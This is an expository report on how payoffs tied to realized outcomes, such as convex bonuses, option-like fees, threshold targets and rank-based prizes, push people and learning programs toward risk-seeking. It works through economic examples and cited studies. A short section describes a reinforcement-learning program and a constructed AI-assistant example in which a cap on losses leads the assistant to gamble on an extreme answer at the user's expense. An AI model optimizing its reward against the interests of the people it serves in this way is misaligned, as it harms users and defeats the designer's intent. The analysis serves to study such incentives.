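# Risk-Seeking Behavior Induced by Rewarding Realized Outcomes

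## How a reward for results can make a gamble worth taking

A realized outcome is what happened after a decision, as opposed to what could have been expected beforehand. Many rewards depend on realized outcomes, partly because outcomes are easier to see than the quality of the decisions behind them. A fund manager earns a bonus on last year's profit, a salesperson earns commission on closed deals, and a computer program in training scores a point when its answer passes a test. Rewards like these can make a gamble worth taking for the person or program being rewarded, even when it is bad on average for whoever set the reward. They can also make people refuse risks that were worth taking.

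The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a coin flip for $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. A payoff function is the rule that turns an outcome into the reward a person or program receives. When someone makes a choice on behalf of a business owner, the owner bears the outcome but the person choosing receives the payoff, so the choice with the higher expected payoff can have the lower expected value for the owner.

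### A bonus that pays for the worse bet

Suppose an employee must choose between a safe project that returns 100 and a gamble that returns either 60 or 130 with equal chance, for an expected value of 95. An employer who cares about the average return wants the safe project. The employee's contract pays a bonus of 10 percent of any return above 100.

| | Result | Bonus | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
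| Safe project | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gamble, good case | 130 | 3 | 127 |
| Gamble, bad case | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Gamble, on average | 95 | 1.5 | 93.5 |

An employee who maximizes the expected bonus takes the gamble. The employer gives up 6.5 on average so that the employee can gain 1.5.

The size of the loss in the bad case doesn't enter the employee's sum at all. Replace the 60 with 0, and the gamble's expected value drops to 65 while the expected bonus stays at 1.5. Nor does the employee need to enjoy gambling. The safe project pays a bonus of zero for certain, and the gamble pays zero or 3, so even a very timid employee does at least as well by gambling, provided that a bad result costs nothing beyond the bonus. (In real jobs it often costs more than that.)

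If the employer instead pays 10 percent of the whole result, the safe project earns the employee 10 and the gamble earns 9.5 on average, so the employee's interest lines up with the employer's again. This contract rewards realized outcomes just as much as the first, but its payoff has a different shape.

### Convex, concave and threshold payoffs

The first contract has a convex payoff: it rises faster as outcomes improve, being flat up to 100 and sloping upward after that. Fees that work like stock options have the same bend. With a convex payoff, more spread at the same average raises the expected reward. The general statement is Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex payoff f and any uncertain outcome X:

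E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

Here E is the expected value. In words, the average payoff is at least as large as the payoff of the average result. In the bonus example, the average payoff is 1.5, while the payoff of the average result is f(95) = 0. This happens because a straight line segment between two points on a convex curve never dips below the curve. The average payoff of a gamble with two outcomes lies on the segment, and the payoff of its average result lies on the curve directly below.

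A gamble pays the same on average as getting its average outcome for sure when the payoff is a straight line, or when every possible outcome falls on the same straight stretch of a bent one. Under the bonus contract, an even chance of 110 or 130 earns 2 on average, the same as a sure 120. The bend matters only when the possible outcomes lie on both sides of it.

Jensen's inequality compares a gamble with a sure result equal to the gamble's average, but the employee in the example gave up 5 of expected result to take the gamble. The sacrifice could be larger. If the safe project returned 114, its bonus would be 1.4 and the gamble's expected bonus would still be 1.5, so an employee maximizing the expected bonus would give up 19 of expected result for an extra 0.1. The safe project offers the higher expected bonus only if it returns more than 115.

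A concave payoff rises more slowly as outcomes improve, so a gamble can pay less on average than a certain result with the same expected value. Suppose the employee earns 10 percent of the result but nothing for any part of it above 100. The safe project pays the employee 10. A different gamble, with an even chance of 60 or 150, has an expected value of 105 and would be better for the employer, but the employee turns it down because it pays them 6 or 10, an average of 8.

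A threshold reward is a fixed bonus for reaching a target, with nothing for falling short. It makes people cautious when they can reach the target safely and makes them gamble when they can't. Suppose the bonus is 2 and the choice is between the original two projects. With the target at 100, the safe project earns 2 for certain and the gamble earns 1 on average. With the target at 120, the safe project earns nothing and the gamble still earns 1 on average.

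In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) gave the standard definition of "more spread at the same average." A mean-preserving spread moves some probability from the middle of a distribution to both tails while keeping the average the same. They proved that this is equivalent to adding noise that averages zero whatever the original outcome, and to making a change that every risk-averse person dislikes. It follows that a mean-preserving spread never lowers the expected value of a convex payoff. If the employee's gamble widens from 60 or 130 to 20 or 170, the average stays at 95 but the expected bonus rises from 1.5 to 3.5.

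Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the more familiar measure of risk, but Rothschild and Stiglitz argued that it is the wrong one. Under the bonus contract, the original gamble has a variance of 1,225. A project that returns 100 in fifty-nine cases out of sixty and loses 200 in the remaining one also averages 95 and has a higher variance, 1,475, but it never earns a bonus. An employer who banned projects with a variance above 1,300 would forbid this project, which the bonus gives nobody a reason to choose, and still allow the original gamble, which does the damage.

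### Taste, payoff and standing

Someone may take a bad gamble because the payoff makes it worthwhile, because they like risk, or because they are behind and trying to catch up. Observers can easily confuse these causes, which call for different remedies.

Economists describe a person's taste for risk with a utility function u, which assigns a value to each amount of money. In the MIT lecture slides *Attitudes toward Risk*, Wolitzky defines a risk-averse person as one who always prefers receiving a gamble's expected value for certain to taking the gamble. A risk-loving (or risk-seeking) person always prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral person is indifferent. By Jensen's inequality, these attitudes correspond exactly to concave, convex and linear utility, respectively. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds just as good as the gamble.

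Agents can be more or less averse to risk. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to follow the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. For an agent with this utility, a coin flip for $100 has a certainty equivalent of about $38, so the agent prefers a sure $40 to the flip. It still prefers a 75 percent chance of $600 to a sure $5. At higher stakes, the same formula leads to very cautious choices. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and chooses between a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000 and an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000, and in either case it loses the whole $70,000 if the gamble fails. An agent following the formula chooses the gamble for $28,000, giving up more than $660,000 in expected value to reduce the chance of ruin from 22 percent to 14 percent.

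A person with utility u facing payoff f compares choices by E[u(f(X))], so the choice depends on both their attitude to risk and the payoff. In the version where the safe project returns 114, the employee chooses between a sure bonus of 1.4 and an even chance of 3 or nothing. A risk-neutral employee gambles because the expected bonus is 1.5, but a sufficiently risk-averse one keeps the 1.4. Risk aversion can therefore offset the effect of a mildly convex payoff, but it can't do so under the original contract, where the gamble could never leave the employee worse off.

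Laboratory experiments can vary the payoff and measure the effect on risk-taking. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013) had people make risky decisions on behalf of others. Decision makers with hedged compensation contracts or tournament pay exposed the others to more risk than a baseline group without such incentives did. The response was strong, though altruistic preferences softened it. Rank-based pay does not always produce gambling. In *Grind or Gamble*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström found high spread when the winner took everything, but low spread and a high average when the scheme only punished one loser.

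A person's standing, meaning their position relative to rivals or a target, affects risk-taking partly through the payoff. If the employee in the bonus example has already banked 50 from a good first half of the year, every result rises by 50. The safe choice now gives 150 and a bonus of 5, while the gamble gives 110 or 180 and an average bonus of 4.5. The employee plays it safe because both of the gamble's outcomes are above the bend, even though the contract and the employee's taste for risk are the same as before.

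People may also want to be ahead of others whether or not it pays. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) describes a portfolio experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler in which participants could see their relative position. Those who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those who were ahead moved toward assets with a small chance of a large loss. This happened under both competitive and noncompetitive pay, which suggests social motives more than money.

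Brookins and colleagues' own experiment gives only partial support. Their subjects guessed whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. They could first spend resources on gathering evidence, which made each guess safer but left less for later ones. Subjects' relative position had some effect on their behavior when pay was competitive and they had feedback about their peers, but no similar effect when pay was noncompetitive. The tasks differ enough that the two results don't flatly contradict each other, but we can't safely assume that people will pursue rank for its own sake.

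In the same experiment, competition did not always increase risk-taking. Without any information about peers, subjects under competitive pay gathered more evidence than those under noncompetitive pay. They gathered less once subjects learned both what their peers were doing and how well those peers were scoring. The same pay scheme can therefore have different effects depending on what the contestants can see.

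### Risk-neutral about reward, risk-seeking about the outcome

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. At each step the program observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. One complete run, such as a single game of chess, is an episode, and the total reward collected in an episode is the return. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. This objective is neutral about risk in the reward, so a guaranteed return of 5 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 10.

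The designer of a learning program usually cares about an outcome other than the reward number, such as money earned, patients treated or users satisfied. If X is that outcome and the reward is f(X), the learner maximizes E[f(X)], so a convex f makes it favor spread in X. A program successfully trained on the bonus contract, with the bonus as its reward, chooses the gamble because the gamble's expected reward is 1.5 rather than 0. The program is risk-neutral toward the reward but risk-seeking toward the outcome, which is consistent because the two are different quantities.

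The bend in f doesn't have to come from anything the designer wrote down. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop once their budget runs out, and work through the case of an AI assistant whose budget is a user's goodwill. A satisfied user is worth 10 points, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can do one of three things:

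- Ask for more detail, which leaves the user neutral for certain. Expected reward: 1.
- Give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90 percent of the time and dissatisfies the user otherwise. Expected reward: 7.
- Give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95 percent of the time and leaves the user very dissatisfied otherwise. Expected reward: 4.5.

The moderate answer is clearly best. But suppose one round remains and the user's goodwill stands at 10. If goodwill reaches zero, the user leaves, so the assistant can lose at most 10 points. A loss of 20 and a loss of 100 both count as 10. The expected rewards become 1 for asking, 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the extreme one, so the assistant gives the extreme answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the objective here "ostensibly risk neutral", and the description fits because no one set out to reward risk. The cutoff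 on losses made the payoff convex, as the floor of zero did for the employee's bonus.

With more rounds to play, the agent also has a reason to be careful, because if it runs out of budget, it loses all the reward it could have collected later. Whether this outweighs the incentive to gamble depends on the budget and on how many rounds remain. The assistant is a constructed example, not a trained system, so it illustrates the incentive but doesn't show how often real systems face it.

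The next sections cover bonuses, options and targets, then prizes awarded by rank, the choices of leaders and trailers before a deadline, and the evidence on fund managers. Later sections cover pay that makes people too cautious and performance measures that are hard to game. The remaining sections are about learning systems, including writing a reward, training game-playing programs and language models, choosing a risk-sensitive objective, and testing a trained model for gambling. The report ends with what the evidence supports.

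## Checking the shape of the payoff: bonuses, options and targets

The quickest way to find out where a reward favors gambling is to graph it. The horizontal axis shows the outcome that the employer or designer cares about, and the vertical axis shows everything the person receives, including any cap and the cost of losing the job. A straight line joins the payoffs at a plausible bad result and a plausible good one, on either side of the result the person currently expects. If the line passes above the payoff at the expected result, more spread in outcomes raises the expected reward, and if it passes below, more spread lowers it.

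Many company bonus plans have a threshold, a range in which the bonus rises with results, and a cap. Suppose a sales director earns no bonus for sales below 80 percent of the target, $20,000 at 80 percent, and $1,000 more for each further percentage point, up to a cap of $60,000. The table compares steady sales with an even chance of sales 10 points lower or higher.

| Expected sales (% of target) | Bonus if steady | Bonus 10 points lower or higher | Average if spread | The plan favors |
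|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | $0 | $0 or $28,000 | $14,000 | Gambling |
| 82 | $22,000 | $0 or $32,000 | $16,000 | Caution |
| 100 | $40,000 | $30,000 or $50,000 | $40,000 | Neither |
| 118 | $58,000 | $48,000 or $60,000 | $54,000 | Caution |

A director who expects 78 gains from a gamble that a director who expects 82 would pay to avoid, mostly because the bonus jumps at 80. If the bonus started from zero at 80 and rose at the same rate, gambling from 78 would gain only $4,000 on average instead of $14,000. But gambling from 82 would also raise the average bonus, because the payoff would still bend at 80 and a director just above 80 would no longer risk losing the jump.

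### A performance fee is a call option

A call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike. When the option expires, it is worth the amount by which the market price exceeds the strike, or nothing if the price is lower. Traders describe an option as in the money when the price is above the strike and out of the money when it is below. A fund manager who keeps a share of the gains above a benchmark holds the same kind of claim on the fund:

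payoff = K + α × max(0, X − P)

Here X is the fund's final value, P is the value it would have had if it had matched the benchmark, α is the manager's share of the gains, and K is the manager's fixed pay.

Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools, often charge "two and twenty." In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) write this fee for each dollar in the fund as 0.02R + 0.2 × max(0, R − 1), where R is the dollar's value at the end of the year. A $100 million fund that gains 10 percent pays $4.2 million, and one that loses 10 percent pays $1.8 million. The manager gains 22 cents from each extra dollar of profit but loses only 2 cents from each extra dollar of loss.

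The value of the 20 percent part rises with volatility, which is the spread of the fund's returns. Suppose that the fund's result relative to its benchmark follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation σ, both in millions of dollars. The expected fee is then

0.2 × [m × Φ(m/σ) + σ × φ(m/σ)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. When m is zero, this simplifies to about 0.08σ, so doubling the spread doubles the fee.

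| Expected result against benchmark ($m) | Expected fee, σ = 10 ($m) | Expected fee, σ = 20 ($m) | Symmetric fee, any σ ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 below | 0.02 | 0.33 | −4 |
| 10 below | 0.17 | 0.79 | −2 |
| Level | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 10 above | 2.17 | 2.79 | 2 |
| 20 above | 4.02 | 4.33 | 4 |

Doubling the spread is worth $0.8 million to the manager when the fund's expected result is level with its benchmark, about $0.6 million when it is 10 away on either side, and about $0.3 million when it is 20 away. Extra volatility is therefore worth most near the strike.

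The last column shows a fulcrum fee, which falls for underperformance by as much as it rises for outperformance. The payoff is a straight line, so the expected fee depends only on the expected result. In the US, section 205 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 allows a mutual fund's adviser to charge the fund a performance fee only if the fee is symmetric in this way.

Even this fee doesn't remove every incentive to take risk. Elton, Gruber and Blake (2003), in *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds*, found that funds with incentive fees picked stocks well and had lower expenses, but also took more risk than other funds and raised their risk after a period of poor performance. One possible reason is that fulcrum fees usually have a maximum and a minimum. Once a fund has done badly enough to reach the minimum, its fee can't fall further but can still rise if performance recovers enough, like the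 pay of the employee in the earlier bonus example.

The rule also leaves out the portfolio manager who picks the investments. The advisory company can pay that manager however it likes. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, cite earlier research in which more than 79 percent of portfolio managers had variable pay tied to performance against a benchmark, with no penalty for falling short. They treat the bonus as an option to swap the benchmark's return for the fund's.

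Lee and colleagues matched 3,265 US stock funds with their announced benchmarks and compared each fund's volatility late in the year with its volatility before. Managers whose funds were close to the benchmark at mid-year raised their risk most, as the option model predicts. Funds with a clear benchmark in the manager's contract showed the strongest effect, and funds without performance pay showed none. When Lee and colleagues assigned each fund a random benchmark instead, the effect disappeared. They estimate that this behavior costs investors about $26 billion a year. Funds choose their own pay contracts, and matching on observable features can't fully correct for that, but the random-benchmark test makes a coincidence less likely. (Advisory companies have a separate reason to take risk, because investors' money tends to follow highly ranked funds.)

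### Why more options can mean less risk

The fee table assumes a manager who cares only about the average fee. Most people dislike risk in their own pay, and options can increase that risk. Ross (2004) showed in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* that no pay schedule makes everyone more willing to take risks.

The argument uses a standard measure of risk aversion, A = −u″/u′, which compares how sharply a person's utility function u bends with how steeply it rises. If the payoff f is smooth and rising, differentiating u(f(x)) twice gives the person's aversion to risk in the outcome x:

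A(f(x)) × f′(x) − f″(x)/f′(x)

The payoff therefore affects the person's appetite for risk in three ways, which Ross calls the convexity, magnification and translation effects. Convexity, the f″/f′ term, makes the person more willing to take risks. Magnification comes from the slope f′. A steeper payoff turns the same gamble in the share price into a larger gamble in the person's own wealth, which makes a risk-averse person more careful. Translation is the change in A when the payoff makes the person richer or poorer, and it can raise or lower the appetite for risk. An option's payoff is convex only at the strike, so well above it only magnification and translation remain.

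Suppose an executive has $50,000 in cash and 500 options with a strike of $100. The share price is $150. A risky project would take it to $120 or $190 with equal chance, for an average of $155, so shareholders who care about the average want the project. If the executive's utility is the logarithm of wealth, an even chance of two amounts is worth the same as a certain amount equal to the square root of their product. Without the project, the executive has $75,000. With it, the executive has an even chance of $60,000 or $95,000, which is worth about $75,500. The executive therefore accepts the project.

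If the board doubles the grant to 1,000 options, the executive has $100,000 without the project, and $70,000 or $140,000 with it. That gamble is worth only about $99,000 to the executive, who is now richer but also more cautious, and turns the project down.

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, showed that a risk-averse manager who holds an option on a fund and can adjust its risk continuously trades so that the option ends up either far in the money or far out of it. For example, suppose a manager has $4 million of other wealth, receives 20 percent of any fund value above $100 million, and has utility equal to the square root of wealth in millions. If the fund finishes at $110 million, the manager's utility is 2.45. An even chance of finishing at zero or $220 million gives an average of 3.65, so the manager prefers the gamble. At $300 million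 the manager's utility is 6.63, and an even chance of zero or $600 million gives an average of only 6.10, so the manager declines it.

The manager's risk-taking therefore depends heavily on the fund's current value. As assets fall toward zero, volatility in Carpenter's model goes to infinity, because the manager has almost nothing left to lose and needs a huge gain to reach the strike. When the fund has done very well, the manager moderates its risk. An earlier version, *The Optimal Dynamic Investment Policy for A Fund Manager* (Carpenter, 1997), showed that for managers whose aversion to proportional risk stays constant, volatility settles at the level they would choose for their own money, known as the Merton constant. In some cases volatility is lower with the option than without it. Giving the manager more options also reduces volatility, as it did for the executive above.

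This is consistent with the fee table, in which volatility was worth most near the strike, because the table compares a fixed increase in spread at different distances from the strike, while Carpenter's manager can increase spread without limit. Lee and colleagues found both patterns. Risk rose among funds close to the benchmark and among funds with extremely poor results, and they attribute the second increase to managers trying to save their jobs.

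### High-water marks

Hedge fund contracts often include a high-water mark, which is the highest value on which the investor has already paid a performance fee. The manager earns a fee only on gains above it. Suppose a fund goes from 100 to 120, back to 100 and up to 120 again over three years. A 20 percent fee on each year's gains pays the manager 4 in the first year and 4 in the third, although investors gained only 20 overall. With a high-water mark, the manager earns 4 in the first year and nothing in the third.

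The high-water mark stops the manager from earning fees on the same gain twice, but after a loss it leaves the manager with an option that is out of the money. If the fund falls from 100 to 80, a recovery to 95 earns no performance fee. A manager who expects the fund to close next year therefore has little reason to avoid a large risk. One who expects to run it for many more years has a reason for restraint, because another big loss would make all later fees harder to earn. The AI assistant with a limited stock of goodwill in the previous section faced the same trade-off.

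Kazemi and Li found that hedge fund managers raised volatility when their fee option was out of the money, and were more likely to do so the longer they had gone without collecting a performance fee. Managers of small, young or less liquid funds did not behave this way, plausibly because they have more to lose if the fund fails or because they can't change their holdings quickly.

### How to gamble when only the target counts

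A target that pays nothing for near misses affects whether people bet, how many bets they make, and how large those bets are. Dubins and Savage (1965) analyzed this problem in *How to Gamble If You Must*. Suppose someone has $500, needs $1,000, and has no use for any smaller amount. They can only get it by playing American roulette, on a wheel with 38 pockets, 18 of them red. A bet on red doubles the stake with probability p = 18/38 and loses it with probability q = 20/38. Betting the whole $500 on one spin succeeds with probability 18/38, or about 47.4 percent.

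Suppose the gambler makes $10 bets instead, starting with 50 chips and stopping at 100 or zero. Let h(i) be the chance of reaching 100 from i chips. One bet moves the gambler up or down by a single chip, so

h(i) = p × h(i+1) + q × h(i−1)

Since p + q = 1, rearranging gives

h(i+1) − h(i) = (q/p) × [h(i) − h(i−1)]

Each extra chip therefore raises the chance of success by r = q/p = 10/9 times as much as the chip before it. Adding up these steps, with h(0) = 0 and h(100) = 1, gives

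h(i) = (rⁱ − 1)/(r¹⁰⁰ − 1), and so h(50) = 1/(r⁵⁰ + 1)

Since (10/9)⁵⁰ is about 194, the chance of success is 1/195, or about 0.5 percent. The same formula gives 44.8 percent for $250 bets, 37.1 percent for $100 bets and 25.9 percent for $50 bets.

Small bets fail because they involve wagering more money in total, and every dollar wagered loses 5.3 cents on average. A single $500 bet loses about $26 on average. On average, a gambler who bets $10 at a time makes about 940 bets, wagers about $9,400 in total, and loses about $495.

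Dubins and Savage call the better strategy bold play, in which the gambler stakes everything at every turn, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. They proved that when all bets pay even money and the odds are unfavorable, no other strategy has a higher chance of success. Roulette's longer-odds bets do slightly better. A gambler can bet on a single number, which pays 35 to 1, staking just enough to reach $1,000 with a win and raising the stake after each loss. This succeeds about 48 percent of the time, because the gambler wagers less money on average before reaching the target or going broke.

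When the odds are favorable, small bets become the better choice. If each bet won 55 percent of the time, $10 bets would reach $1,000 with a probability above 99.99 percent, compared with 55 percent for a single bet.

Bold play is best for a gambler who has to reach the target, but one who wanted as much money as possible would keep the $500 and not play. A sales team that can't reach its quota through ordinary work is in a similar position to the gambler who needs the target, and putting all its effort into one unlikely deal may be its best chance of a bonus. If a team suddenly concentrates its effort on a few risky deals, its manager should check whether it can still reach the target by normal means.

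### Did stock options make executives take more risk?

Chief executives often receive options on their company's shares, usually with a strike price equal to the share price on the grant date. In theory, these options can lead executives to take either more or less risk, so data are needed to determine the effect. A simple comparison of companies can mislead, though, because a board that sees many good risky projects may grant more options for that reason.

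Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoided this problem by using the timing of grant cycles. Many boards set option grants for about two years at a time. Under a fixed-value plan, the chief executive receives options of the same value each year of a cycle, and that value tends to jump when a new cycle begins. Shue and Townsend predicted when each cycle would start from the length of the previous one, so the board's response to current conditions couldn't affect the prediction. Their data covered large and medium-sized US companies from 1992 to 2010.

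In predicted first years, the value of new options rose about 15 percent more than in other years, and the volatility of the company's shares also rose. A 10 percent increase in new options raised volatility by about 0.011, or 3.8 percent of the median of 0.29. When a new cycle was due but option pay didn't increase, risk didn't change significantly. This suggests that the options caused the change, rather than something else at the start of a cycle.

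Under a fixed-number plan, the executive receives the same number of options every year, so the value of the grant rises with the share price. In a second method, Shue and Townsend compared how executives on the two plans responded to industry-wide stock returns, which no single executive controls. Across the two methods, they estimated that a 10 percent increase in options raised volatility by 2.8 to 4.2 percent.

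Extra borrowing explains nearly half of the increase in share volatility, since debt makes shares more volatile even when the company's business stays the same. The effect on investment was small and statistically uncertain, so there is stronger evidence that companies changed their financing than that executives chose bolder projects. New options had three to five times as much effect when they made up a large part of the executive's unexercised options. This fits Ross's account, since an executive who already holds many options is more exposed to magnification.

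Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, reached a different conclusion by studying an accounting rule, FAS 123R, which took effect in December 2005. Until then, most companies could grant options without recording any expense. The rule ended that advantage without changing the incentives an option gives its holder. Options as a share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points on average, and the convexity of their pay fell significantly. If convex pay had been driving risk, companies should have become safer, but Hayes and colleagues found little sign of a matching fall in risky investment, risky financing or overall risk.

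Shue and Townsend object that companies which cut options also granted more shares, many of which vested only if performance passed a threshold. Such shares have an option-like payoff, so pay may have stayed more convex than it appeared. The rule also applied to every company at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Hayes and colleagues measured what happened when companies replaced options with other performance pay, while Shue and Townsend looked at executives who received more options with little change in the rest of their pay. Both results could be correct, but Shue and Townsend's design gives the better estimate of the effect of an extra option grant.

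Evidence from the rule change is mixed. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk* covers oil and gas producers from 2003 to 2007 and reports that companies that had relied on options hedged much more against price changes after the rule took effect. Executives can change hedging quickly, and a study of one volatile industry may detect a response that disappears in an average across all companies.

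Shue and Townsend caution against multiplying their estimate by the whole growth in option pay. Option pay surged over their sample period, yet the overall volatility and borrowing of large public companies stayed roughly stable, so other forces must have pushed the other way. A rise in volatility isn't necessarily bad for shareholders, but *Swinging for the fences* reports that chief executives with many options produced more big losses than big gains.

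### Owners with nothing left to lose

A company's shareholders hold a call option too. They receive whatever remains after the company pays its debts, and limited liability means they owe nothing if the assets fall short. Suppose a bank has assets of 98 and owes its depositors 100. If it closes now, the owners receive nothing and the government's deposit insurance pays 2. If it first takes a gamble that leaves assets of 110 or 76 with equal chance, the expected value of the assets falls to 93. The owners then receive 10 or nothing, 5 on average, while the insurer's expected cost rises from 2 to 12.

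Many American savings and loan associations were in this position in the 1980s. They had made long-term mortgages at low fixed rates, and when interest rates rose, they had to pay depositors more than the mortgages earned. Regulators let many insolvent associations stay open, and because the government insured the deposits, savers had little reason to withdraw their money. Curry and Shibut (2000), in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

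The size of the losses doesn't prove that owners gambled, since rising interest rates had already made many associations insolvent. Better evidence comes from comparing shareholder-owned associations with mutuals, which had no shareholders to collect the gains from a successful gamble. Esty (1997), in *Organizational Form and Risk Taking in the Savings and Loan Industry*, found that profits varied more at the shareholder-owned associations. After converting from mutual to shareholder ownership, associations moved into riskier assets and their profits became more variable. Owners who already wanted to take more risk may have been more likely to convert, so the conversions don't isolate the effect of the payoff.

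Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, explained some of the losses differently. They argued that owners of an insured institution could profit without a successful gamble, even if the institution was certain to fail, by using inflated accounts to pay themselves more than it was worth. Requiring owners to put in more of their own money discourages both gambling and looting, but a limit on risky investments does little to stop owners from taking money out as dividends.

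## Predicting risk-taking when prizes go by rank

A rank-order tournament awards prizes by the order of results, not their size. The reward for a given score depends on how everyone else did, so a contestant can't graph the payoff in advance the way someone with a bonus or an option can. They can, however, graph the chance of winning at each score. With ten contestants, one prize, and rivals' scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a score of 0 wins 0.2 percent of the time, a score of 1 wins 21 percent, and a score of 2 wins 81 percent. The curve is almost flat around the average score and steep above it, much like the bonus contract that made the employee gamble.

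In all the contests below, everyone starts level. A known lead or deficit changes the calculation.

### Choosing effort, then choosing spread

Lazear and Rosen (1981) built the standard model of a tournament to explain why firms pay by rank at all. Two workers compete for a first prize W₁ and a second prize W₂. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, and the higher output wins. When both work equally hard, a little more effort raises the chance of winning at a rate g(0), which is the height at zero of the probability curve for the difference in their luck. Each worker adds effort μ until the expected gain matches the cost of one more unit, C′(μ):

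(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(μ)

The employer can raise effort by widening the gap between the prizes, and only has to see who did better, not by how much.

If each worker's luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then g(0) is about 0.28/σ, so workers put in less effort when σ is larger. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) lets workers choose the spread of their output as well as its average. Suppose the prizes are 100 and 0, effort costs μ²/2, and each worker picks a spread of 10 or 20 before deciding how hard to work.

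| Spreads chosen | Effort of each worker | Each worker's chance of winning | Expected prize minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 2.8 | 50% | 46.0 |
| 20 and 10 | 1.8 | 50% | 48.4 |
| 20 and 20 | 1.4 | 50% | 49.0 |

Adding spread does not make either worker more likely to win, but the extra luck makes effort count for less, so both work less hard. The only equilibrium in Hvide's model has excessive risk and low effort. If workers can add unlimited spread without penalty, effort falls to zero however large the prize gap, because they can always add enough luck to cancel the incentive from a bigger prize.

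Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the worker with the "most moderate" output, for example whoever lands closest to a level the employer sets. Taking more risk then makes a worker less likely to win, and when workers take little risk, one who slacks off falls visibly short of the level. Low risk and high effort can be an equilibrium under such a rule. But the rule also penalizes exceptionally good results, and Hvide uses it to explain workplace norms that encourage mediocrity.

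The prediction of high risk depends on workers judging their own ability correctly. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) extends Hvide's model to workers who overrate themselves. Each believes they are the favorite, and a favorite wants luck to matter less, so they may choose less risk than workers who judge themselves correctly.

### The share of contestants who win

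With two equal contestants, spread affects effort but leaves the chance of winning alone. In a larger field with few prizes, it raises the chance of winning directly. Return to the ten contestants, and let one of them have mean m and standard deviation s while the other nine keep mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That contestant's chance of coming first is

∫ φ(z) × Φ(m + s × z)⁹ dz

where φ and Φ are the bell-curve height and area from the fee formula, and the integral runs over every possible value of the contestant's luck z. With m = 0 and s = 1, the answer is 10 percent, as it must be. Doubling s to 2 raises it to 23.9 percent.

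The contestant can give up a lot of mean score for this spread and still improve their chance of winning. With a mean half a point lower, they win 17.1 percent of the time. Their mean would have to fall by about 1.2 points, more than a full standard deviation of their rivals' scores, before their chance dropped back to 10 percent. This is bad for anyone using the contest to find the best person, because the contestant who is half a point worse on average wins almost twice as often as any single rival (about 9 percent).

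If all ten contestants make the same trade, each again has a 10 percent chance of winning, and the average score drops by half a point. A client who commissions ten designs and builds only the best one still gains, because the average best score rises from about 1.5 to about 2.6. An employer who has to use the work of all ten loses an average of half a point on each.

The advice reverses when almost everyone wins. Suppose nine of the ten contestants receive the same prize and the last gets nothing. Because the bell curve is symmetric, a contestant with a standard deviation of 2 comes last as often as first, 23.9 percent of the time. Doubling the spread therefore cuts the chance of a prize from 90 percent to 76.1 percent.

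| Number of equal prizes | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 10% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 97.7% | 90% | 76.1% |

With five prizes, the contestant wins by finishing in the top half, and spread makes no difference. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, proved more generally that a riskier distribution is better when fewer than half of the contestants win, and a safer one is better when more than half win. This holds even when everyone can adjust their spread, because the same choice is best whatever the others do.

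Their second result concerns the correlation between a contestant's result and those of rivals. Contestants do better with a low correlation when winners are few and a high one when winners are many. Suppose that half the variance in each rival's score comes from one shared bet, such as a bet that share prices will rise. A tenth contestant who makes the same bet to the same degree wins 10 percent of the time. One who stays out of it wins 21 percent of the time, and one who makes the opposite bet wins 26 percent. In all three cases, the contestant's score has the same mean and standard deviation as the rivals' scores, so an overseer who checks only each person's volatility would miss the difference.

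### When contestants can build any gamble

Assuming that outcomes follow a bell curve rules out many useful gambles, such as a small chance of a huge gain combined with a near-certain small loss. Seel and Strack (2013) dropped this assumption. In their contest, each player privately watches a balance that moves up and down at random, and decides when to stop. A balance that hits zero stays there. The player who stops with the highest balance takes the only prize. If the balance has no average tendency to rise or fall, a player can choose when to stop so as to produce any distribution of final balances with no negative values and an average equal to the starting balance.

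Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, solved this game for any schedule of prizes. Putting ten players who each start with 100 into their solution gives the following:

| Number of equal prizes | Highest possible result | Median result | Chance of finishing below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 72% |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 39% |
| 9 | 111 | 111 | 6% |

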